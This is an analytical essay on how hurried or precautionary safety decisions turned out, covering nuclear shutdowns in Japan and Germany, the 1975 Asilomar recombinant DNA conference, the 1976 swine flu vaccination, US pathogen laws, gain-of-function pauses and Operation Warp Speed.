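After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped using all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as a natural experiment, since the accident had caused it rather than a change in household demand. Higher prices led people to use less energy, and more people died during very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimate that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

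The deaths from cold should be weighed against the deaths that another accident might have caused, because closing the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. Comparing them with the deaths from the accident that had already happened can't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. In March 2011 nobody knew whether other reactors had similar weaknesses, and Japan could expect more earthquakes. A short shutdown to inspect the reactors would have been reasonable even if it led to some deaths.

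That justification weakened with time. Japan's reactors closed gradually, as most of them stopped for scheduled routine maintenance and then stayed closed. The first restart under new safety rules came in August 2015, more than four years after the accident. Much of the harm that Neidell and colleagues describe therefore came from a long series of decisions not to restart reactors, and the government had time to reconsider each one.

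The government could also have prevented some of the deaths without restarting a reactor, for example by paying part of poorer households' heating bills. The estimate covers the combined effect of the shutdown and the price rise that followed, and a different energy policy could have allowed the shutdown without the price rise. But a government concentrating on radiation may not think to look for deaths from cold, which happen in people's homes and which doctors are unlikely to blame on a closed power station.

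### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear capacity immediately after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels shortened people's lives.

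*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes how researchers estimated how the electricity system would have worked if the closed reactors had stayed open. They trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power station's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits, then compared its predictions with and without the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

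An earlier version of the study gave higher figures. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70% of it from 1,100 extra deaths. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* put the cost of the pollution alone at $8.7 billion, or about $8 million per death. Any such total depends heavily on the value researchers place on a life and on how many deaths they attribute to pollution.

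The closures lower the risk of a nuclear accident, but this benefit is much harder to measure. Suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. To be worth €3 billion a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident about every 170 years, a yearly risk of 0.6%. To be worth €8 billion a year, they would have to prevent one about every 60 years, a yearly risk of 1.6%. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. People especially averse to large disasters would accept a higher cost than this calculation allows, and closing reactors also leaves less waste to store.

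Officials could have foreseen the cost in 2011. Nobody could predict the price of gas or the growth of solar power over the next decade, but scientists already knew that coal smoke kills people, and officials could see that coal plants would replace some of the lost power. A few more months of analysis might have made this clearer to the public, but it might not have changed the decision. Deschenes points out that opposition to nuclear power had been strong in Germany since the 1970s, and that 81% of residents still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. He suggests that nuclear accidents are vivid, while deaths from air pollution are difficult to trace to a particular power station. If so, the problem was mostly how people saw the two risks, and a slower decision would have corrected it only if somebody had used the time to explain them.

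There is better evidence that the pace of closure mattered. *Nuclear phase-out*, a 2025 paper, describes a model by Brigitte Knopf and colleagues that compares closing dates. In the model, ending nuclear power in 2015 instead of 2020 or 2022 would have added 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while keeping the plants open until 2038 would have avoided 45 to 70 million tonnes. A government determined to leave nuclear power could therefore still reduce the harm by closing coal plants before reactors.

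Germany had several years to change the order. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel imports became a security problem, the government reaffirmed that it would close the last three reactors, and they shut down in April 2023. By then, the reactors it had closed within days of the Fukushima accident were much harder to restart, because their owners had begun to dismantle them.

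## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote safety rules for making recombinant DNA, which had not yet hurt anyone, whereas the nuclear safety rules of the 1980s followed accidents. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time it divides, so one experiment can produce enormous amounts.

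Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists other fears from the time, including bacteria that resisted antibiotics or made botulinum toxin. One microbiologist worried that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would use up the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease.

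### From a private worry to a moratorium

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described their plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he dropped the experiment. In 1972 his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA without putting the result into a bacterium. Few people had the skill to copy his method, but by 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed a much easier one.

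Boyer described the recombinant DNA work at a conference in June 1973. The scientists there voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and *Science* published their letter that September. Berg, who later chaired the Academy's committee on the subject, had begun to get calls from researchers who wanted his materials. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine Distillations, some of them described "some kind of horror experiment", and when Berg asked about the danger, he found they hadn't thought about it.

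In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a second letter, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might make bacteria toxic, cancer-causing or resistant to antibiotics. They kept the list short partly so that others would accept it, and every laboratory seems to have complied. A single refusal had defeated Szilárd's secrecy campaign in 1939, but this field was small and its most respected members had signed the letter. They also promised an international meeting early in 1975, which James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had suggested partly to keep the delay short. Wartime nuclear secrecy had no such end point and lasted for decades.

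Biologists could hardly have started sooner. David Baltimore, an organiser of the 1975 meeting, told Grace that the new methods took him completely by surprise, and she found no evidence that anyone had foreseen them many years ahead. Earlier preparation would have had to be general, such as better training in handling dangerous microbes.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Working groups had been preparing for months, and some of their leaders had written to colleagues to ask what could go wrong. But by the last evening the participants still hadn't agreed. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now regretted it, complained that nobody could measure the risks.

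That evening several lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if an experiment hurt someone. Berg thought this changed the outcome dramatically. According to Inf'OGM, a campaign site on genetically modified organisms, he also credited a suggestion to grade experiments by risk and set different precautions for each grade. The organisers stayed up late drafting a statement, and Berg presented it the next morning.

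The organisers had decided against a vote because they expected to lose it. When one of them, Sydney Brenner, asked for a vote anyway, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement. The agreement may have been weaker than this suggests. Ephraim Anderson, a participant, said people had voted yes "in order to meet the deadline and get out", without knowing exactly what the final document would contain. Cohen recalled that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. Another participant, Robert Sinsheimer, thought the final report differed in several significant ways from the draft he had voted on.

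Time pressure made this part of the process less careful, and the scientists created most of that pressure themselves. While the moratorium held, nobody was doing the experiments that worried them most, so another month of talks would not have exposed anyone to a new germ. But many of them wanted to get back to work, and they feared that the government would write the rules if they didn't. The voluntary halt might also have broken down if the meeting had ended without a decision.

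The overnight statement was only a draft. The organisers revised it after the meeting, and the Academy approved a final version on 20 May. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted interim rules the day after the conference but took another 16 months to write its own guidelines. When its committee produced a draft in July 1975, 48 biologists complained that it substantially lowered the safety standards. The committee then compared three drafts to write a final version, and the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976 after public hearings. Scientists therefore had rough rules to follow while the NIH wrote more careful ones, which is much safer than making hurried rules permanent.

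### Weapons and ethics

At the opening session, Baltimore excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the discussion. Berg and another organiser, Maxine Singer, later said that there wasn't enough time and that it was too early to discuss such speculative uses. But Berg also told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and Baltimore said they felt unqualified to answer ethical questions for everybody else. A longer meeting would therefore probably have left out both subjects too. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg and Baltimore believe it succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions.

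The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight. According to Matthew Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. But an international convention had already banned such weapons, so a few more days of discussion among biologists would probably have achieved little. One working group did call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. Baltimore later wrote to the American arms control agency to ask whether the existing convention covered such work.

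### Matching precautions to risk

The final statement, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment relies on weakened bacteria, and on carriers for the added DNA that can't spread to other hosts, so that anything that gets out should die. The precautions increased with the estimated risk:

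| Estimated risk | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | Staff only, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside | Only ones much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
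| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air | Only rigorously tested ones that can't grow outside the laboratory |

Scientists were to put off some experiments entirely, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Combining the two kinds of containment can make an accident far less likely. Suppose one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory, and one escaped bacterium in a million survives. If the two safeguards fail independently, one bacterium in a trillion will escape and survive. But in 1975 scientists were still developing the weakened strains, which proved hardier than they had hoped. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later showed that disabled *E. coli* could live on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had burst. If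 one escaped bacterium in a hundred survives, instead of one in a million, the risk is 10,000 times greater.

Berg and colleagues expected to be wrong about some of the risks. They called their gradings "interim assignments", recommended strict protection at first, and proposed reconsidering it at annual meetings. They also asked for research into whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, which would show whether the precautions were necessary. They specified some changes in advance, such as allowing work on well-studied pieces of virus DNA to move from moderate-risk to low-risk laboratories once safer bacteria were available. Five years later, Collingridge likewise recommended favouring measures that are easy to correct.

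Relaxing these rules was easier than tightening them would have been. If an experiment had looked more dangerous than expected, scientists could have moved it to a stricter grade, but they could not have made the strictest grade much stricter. Grace doubts that scientists would have stopped a large part of their research over a moderate but unproven risk, since many had careers at stake and some thought nobody should ever restrict science.

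She also explains that the value of the rules depends on the kind of danger they were meant to prevent. Suppose a microbe escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions halve that rate. If the microbe causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

### Whether scientists should have known better

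The danger from recombinant DNA accidents turned out to be almost nonexistent. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Grace concludes that the conference improved general laboratory safety and plausibly averted government regulation, though MIRI notes that nobody separately vetted her conclusions. She also finds that the scientists were worried about experiments they could already do, and Baltimore told her that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Asilomar is therefore evidence about responding quickly to a danger that seems near, but provides little evidence about preparing for one decades away.

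Scientists disagree about whether the fear was reasonable in 1975. Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake, and Berg said that many of his colleagues think they should have known better. One of the main arguments against the danger was available by September 1974, when Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, wrote to Berg that bacteria in nature, including those in the gut, were combining DNA all the time. He argued that if the new combinations had an advantage outside the laboratory, they would already be common, so only laboratory workers were at risk. Microbiologists also knew from experience that mutant strains were usually feeble.

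Berg later admitted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he thought caution had been sensible because they had no data. Davis's argument was plausible, but biologists didn't yet know how often bacteria take up foreign DNA. The scientists who wanted precautions didn't necessarily expect a disaster. According to Berg, most members of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but nobody could say the risk was zero.

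But "not zero" is a weak reason to stop. Mertz said she wouldn't want to be responsible even if the chance of something dangerous were one in 10<sup>30</sup>. At those odds, an accident that would kill a million people would cause far less than one death on average, and almost any benefit from the research would outweigh the risk. A one in 10,000 chance of the same accident would mean 100 deaths on average, which could easily justify a pause of several months. In 1974 nobody could show which figure was closer to the truth.

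The scientists might have estimated the risk better, and settled the question sooner, if they had invited more experts from the health sciences. Judging whether an altered gut bacterium could cause an epidemic requires knowledge of infectious disease, but most of the participants worked in other fields. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace cites, found that few health scientists attended. The participants also tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous, as Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry because he didn't need the technique himself.

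A pause also gives people time to learn more, but the seven months between the 1974 letter and the conference produced a lot of correspondence and apparently little new evidence. Most of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments scientists did under the rules. By February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. Scientists would have learned less from a longer moratorium than they did from careful experiments, unless they had used it to test whether the bacteria could survive outside the lab.

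### Cambridge and Congress

Serious public debate began after the scientists thought they had settled the matter. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested that scientists there might create an incurable disease or a monster. On 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, residents packed the city hall for a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended to six months, into early 1977.

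The council also set up a review board of local residents, most of them not scientists. They included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Over several months they visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates, Baltimore and George Wald, an opponent of the research. On the board's advice, Cambridge became the first city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The law largely turned the NIH guidelines into local rules.

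The board's conclusion is some evidence that the guidelines were reasonable, since its members had no career in the field and had months to look for faults, yet accepted most of the guidelines. The review wasn't fully independent, because the board had the guidelines from the start. But its conclusion weakens the argument that involving the public would have led to a ban.

Representative Richard Ottinger proposed in early 1977 to punish breaches of the guidelines with prison or fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an 11-member commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, but none became law. Scientists lobbied against them, no accident happened, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill. Berg also thought that people lost interest in a ban once they saw how much money the technique could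 make.

### Guidelines or a statute

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution, and it relaxed the guidelines again the following year. By 2010 it had changed them nearly 30 times. A law that specified the precautions would probably have outlasted the fear that produced it. One Californian bill would have permanently required precautions at least as strict as the NIH's. If it had passed, Californian laboratories might have had to keep taking strict precautions with experiments that good high schools were teaching by 1995.

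A statute doesn't have to be so rigid. Kennedy's commission might have relaxed its licence conditions as evidence came in, and Congress could have given the NIH legal power to update its own rules. The case for the guidelines over a statute therefore mostly supports rules that can be revised without a new law.

A statute would also have covered companies. The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its guidelines, but it had no power over firms that didn't want its grants. Firms complied anyway, and Berg thought they did so more carefully than universities, because their neighbours would have picketed any plant that ignored the rules. Such pressure works well when safety costs little and the public is watching. It would be a poor substitute for law if a company could make large profits from a dangerous experiment and do it unnoticed.

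The success of the guidelines doesn't show that the NIH would have recognised a real danger. The risk was close to zero, so even a careless committee that always voted to relax the rules would have seemed wise. The threat of legislation also helped produce the guidelines. Cobb writes that scientists at Asilomar accepted limits because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

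### Delay, trust and who was in the room

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports three rival views of the 1975 conference, as described by Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise a 50th anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Some people see the 1975 conference as a model of how scientists can govern themselves, some as needless harm to science, and others as a self-serving attempt to escape oversight. Some evidence supports each view.

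Laboratory safety improved, which would have been useful even if nobody had worried about recombinant DNA. The technique had attracted biochemists who sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured gallons of bacterial culture down the drain. The guidelines made them learn safer methods. But the guidelines may also have drawn attention away from natural germs, which Baltimore thinks would still make better weapons than artificial ones.

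The formal moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, but Watson said he waited a couple of years to do the work he wanted. The field recovered quickly. By 1980 the NIH was paying for more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and human insulin made with the technique had entered clinical trials. A full account of the delay would include patients who got new drugs later than they could have, and the time Berg and others spent at hearings instead of in their laboratories.

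Berg believed that scientists won the public's trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) says they took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses, and journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants. But the science scholar Benjamin Hurlbut argues, in an anniversary essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that self-regulation secured scientists' freedom in the short run and eventually produced "reactive distrust". Some of the early trust also depended on the public not knowing that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the conference, and Cobb thinks that if it had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

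The choice of participants is harder to defend as a response to time pressure, because the organisers had seven months to invite people. No environmental groups took part, and nobody came from China or the poorer countries of the global South. Krimsky thinks the organisers were very anxious not to lose control of the discussion. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke on the last evening, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio" because this was a decision for society.

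The organisers of the 2025 meeting invited a much wider group. About 300 people from six continents spent four days on subjects that included biological weapons, artificial cells and the ownership of genetic resources. They soon found that they couldn't agree on even one position paper for each of their five themes, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants. This suggests that the narrow agenda of 1975 helped produce a decision in four days, although the scientists in 1975 also had a moratorium to end and a funding agency ready to act on their decision. Cambridge's review board had a wide membership but only one question to answer, and it decided in about half a year.

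## Emergency measures against biological threats

In 1976, a year after biologists at Asilomar worried about a hypothetical epidemic, American health officials thought a real one was beginning and rushed to vaccinate the whole country. The US government has since hurried to respond to anthrax letters, laboratory accidents and COVID-19. Each time, officials skipped some steps of careful work and kept others, so we can ask which omissions caused the harm.

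### Swine flu in 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu. The public health scholar Harvey Fineberg recalls in an interview with WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The soldier had a swine flu virus of the same type as the one that caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about 546,000 Americans.

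The Surgeon General published a framework for dealing with pandemics in 1960. But according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, officials before 1976 mostly began planning only after someone had detected a new virus. Flu vaccine takes months to make, so they had to order it in the spring to have it for the autumn.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a new health secretary, Joseph Califano, traces the decision. In March, David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), wrote a memo recommending vaccine for everyone. The memo described a strong possibility of an epidemic but gave no probability. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, seven weeks after the soldier's death.

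Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that officials decided too early whether to inject the vaccine. They had to decide quickly whether to make it, but could have waited until autumn to decide whether to use it. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's outside advisers, thought it might be better to store the vaccine until a dangerous pandemic had clearly begun. He was a quiet man who didn't press his points, and other advisers barely remembered the suggestion.

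Storing the vaccine would have been risky, because a fast epidemic could have spread through the country before everyone could be vaccinated. The programme eventually vaccinated about 40 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed more than a year to reach all 218 million Americans. If there was a 1% chance of an epidemic that would kill as many Americans as in 1918, and vaccinating people beforehand would save an additional tenth of the victims compared with storing the vaccine, it would save about 550 lives on average. That was a reasonable argument in March for planning to vaccinate beforehand.

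By October the case was much weaker, because eight months had passed without anyone finding the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. If the chance of an epidemic had fallen to 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 27 lives saved, and a rare side effect could easily outweigh that. But the programme had no required review date, and injections began on 1 October.

The side effect was Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, often causing paralysis and sometimes death. Early monitoring suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, and the government suspended the programme in December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies 400 to 450 extra cases in all.

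Slower testing would almost certainly not have found this danger. At one extra case per 100,000 people, a trial that vaccinated 5,000 people would have had only about a 5% chance of producing even one. Officials had also kept a monitoring system in place, which detected the cases within weeks of the first injections.

They lacked an agreed rule for acting on the results. Guillain–Barré syndrome also occurs in people who haven't had a vaccine, and doctors who look harder for a disease find more of it. Leading epidemiologists therefore had to argue about whether the excess was real while the press covered each new case. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, an account by Sencer and a colleague who helped to run the programme, argues that the benefit would have far outweighed the risk if the virus had been spreading. Sencer had an interest in defending his decision, but the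 death rate of the 1918 flu, which killed about one American in 190, supports him on this point. Because no epidemic came, however, even a very small risk was hard to defend.

In 1977, Congress's auditors made one major recommendation, that officials who have to decide on very little evidence should set points at which they will formally reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss it in their closing chapter, *Reflections*. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned Alexander's doubt into a general test in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before committing, decision-makers should say which new facts, by what date, would change their minds. Ford's advisers could have done this in an afternoon, for example by agreeing to store the vaccine if no second outbreak had appeared by September.

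The suspension also held back vaccine against another strain of flu, which the programme had been giving to people at high risk. In February 1977, less than two weeks after taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release it, as he recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg. Health authorities lost credibility too, which may be the most lasting harm because people who distrust one vaccination campaign may refuse the next.

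### Laws on dangerous pathogens after 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that October and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act the following June.

The drafters could work fast because they were building on an existing law. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes a 1996 law that required the health department to list dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer between laboratories. The 2001 Act restricted who could have access to these agents. The 2002 Act extended the rules to possession and use, so a laboratory that had anthrax had to register even if it never sent any to anyone else.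 The FBI also had to check the people who worked with select agents.

Congress kept the list and the agency that ran it and required officials to review the list regularly, so this part of the law was easy to correct. But Congress acted before anybody knew who had sent the letters. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, but he died in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access, and rules that keep outsiders away from pathogens would have done little to stop him. Stricter records and inspections might have made it riskier for him to remove spores.

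*Pathogen Security* reports that the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman warned that the laws might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases the laws were meant to guard against.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. Measured by the number of papers per million dollars of American research funding, the research became roughly two to five times as expensive after the laws.

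But the laws didn't shrink the field. After 2002, more researchers published more papers on these diseases, and the work didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. Researchers did enter and leave the field more quickly than before, a change that Dias and colleagues didn't find in research on a comparison bacterium.

The laws probably harmed research less than the fall in efficiency suggests. The government spent far more on defence against biological weapons after 2001, and some of that money went on buildings, equipment and newcomers who needed years to publish anything. If funding triples while the number of papers only doubles, each paper costs 50% more even if the rules haven't changed. Papers are also an imperfect measure of progress, since one good vaccine is worth more than many minor articles.

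The benefits are harder to measure. The laws may have stopped thefts, deterred people from keeping dangerous microbes, or led laboratories to destroy samples they didn't need. But prevented attacks can't be counted, and there is no similar country without the laws for comparison. Even 20 years without an attack would be weak evidence that the laws worked, because if attacks happened on average once every 20 years without them, there would still be a 37% chance of none in that time. Nobody can therefore say whether the laws were worth their cost, although preventing a single epidemic could outweigh decades of expensive research.

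### Halting gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe in ways that can make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do it to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape or that someone could misuse the results.

In the summer of 2014, US federal laboratories accidentally exposed staff to anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers already doing it to pause voluntarily. The decision was quick and narrow in scope, and officials later let some projects continue. They asked outside experts to assess the risks and benefits, but set no end date. The pause lasted more than three years, whereas the Asilomar moratorium had ended after seven months.

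In December 2017, the health department replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Funding agencies had to send a proposal to a panel before paying for it if they thought the research might create an especially dangerous version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. The panel saw only a handful of projects, perhaps because little research was dangerous enough to qualify or because agencies referred too few proposals.

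In May 2024 the government published a broader policy that gave universities and other research institutions a year to prepare. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had done so.

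The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was due within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. It is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and took 441 days. The deadline carried no penalty for lateness, unlike the drug regulator's review deadlines, which officials usually met.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. If work might meet the definition, scientists can do it only after an independent body reviews it and recommends that it go ahead. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

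Despite the extra time, the policy left much of the practical work to others. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to tell institutions how to comply, though elsewhere it gives departments 180 days to issue their own guidance. The rules mostly don't cover privately funded research, and a working group is to consider what to do about it.

The definition is also broad. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of named microbes, which are clear but can become outdated. The new policy covers work on any microbe if that work could have certain dangerous results and cause serious harm to society. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, objects that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to outbreaks.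 Officials had more than a year to write the definition, so its vagueness is probably not the result of rushing.

The new deadlines were 18 October 2026 for the review body and 17 November for the guidance to institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the research, said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that work it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Even if the agencies met every deadline, a suspension that could have ended after four months would last more than 18 months.

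The same executive order set a deadline for new rules to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen what customers order. Officials issued the rules on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, and the rules will take full effect in October 2027.

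The delay to the research policy left a suspension in place, which mainly held up science, including some that might have helped to protect people. The delay to DNA screening mainly left the public less protected, because sales continued without the stricter checks. A government that expects to miss its deadlines should therefore choose carefully which rule applies in the meantime. In this case, the government could have let the 2024 research policy take effect, suspended only the most worrying projects, and replaced the policy when a better one was ready.

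The screening rules also create another tight schedule. A federal standards agency has to write the technical standards and test the screening systems, and the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but points out that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. The rules don't cover privately funded buyers. NTI wants Congress to extend them to every supplier, and members have introduced bills in both chambers.

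### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to get COVID-19 vaccines much sooner, and the regulator authorised the first one that December. This is the best example of people doing safety work very quickly while still taking most of the usual care.

A company normally tests a vaccine on a few people, then on more, then on thousands, and pays for large-scale production only once success looks likely. This slow sequence protects the company's investors at least as much as it protects patients. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites an estimate that about one in three vaccine candidates for infectious diseases gets from the first human trials to approval, so a company that built a factory for every candidate would waste most of the money it spent on factories.

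If somebody else accepts the financial risk, the steps can overlap. Suppose a vaccine's trials take ten months, and building a factory and making the first doses takes eight. One after the other, they take 18 months. If construction starts on the same day as the trials, the doses are ready by the time the results arrive, and the country gets the vaccine eight months sooner without shortening the trials.

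The government also backed several vaccines at once, partly in case some proved unsafe or ineffective, as *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* explains. If each candidate has a one in three chance and they succeed or fail independently, the odds improve quickly:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one works | Average number that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 2 |
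| 6 | 91% | 4 |
| 10 | 98% | 6.7 |

Real vaccine candidates aren't fully independent. Most of the COVID-19 vaccines targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, so if that had been the wrong target, nearly all of them would have failed. The government reduced the risk of a shared failure by choosing vaccines that used different technologies, but couldn't eliminate it.

#### What the money bought

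The government spent more than $18 billion on developing vaccines and buying doses before the trials had finished, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. Its two main methods were to fund some companies' trials and production whether or not their vaccine worked, and to promise others that it would buy their doses. Under one such promise, Pfizer would receive about $2 billion for 100 million doses once it had a working vaccine, so the company carried the risk of failure. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts all the purchase orders at $29.2 billion.

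Much of this spending was bound to look wasteful afterwards. If the government pays for six factories at $1 billion each and four of the vaccines fail, it loses $4 billion. But if the other two vaccines arrive eight months sooner and prevent 500 deaths a day during that time, they save about 120,000 lives for about $33,000 each, which is better value than most health programmes. The same spending would be hard to justify for a disease that killed five people a day.

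#### What the programme kept

The COVID-19 vaccines still went through each of the usual stages of human trials. Pfizer's final-stage trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. In the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group caught COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group, a reduction of 95%. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* reports that COVID-19 vaccines reached regulators with more evidence of effectiveness than is typical.

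The trials finished quickly partly because the disease was widespread. Researchers have to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the two groups, which takes months during a large epidemic but years when a disease is rare, even with unlimited funding.

In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith suggested saving time by replacing the last stage of vaccine testing with a much riskier "challenge" trial, in which researchers would vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes how the promise of saving months and thousands of lives convinced many people. The proposal was reasonable when nobody knew how long ordinary trials would take, but they turned out to be fast enough. A challenge trial would also have provided less evidence about rare side effects and about how well the vaccine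 protected old people, because it uses far fewer volunteers, who are normally young and healthy.

The regulator also required about two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half the participants, a wait that money couldn't shorten.

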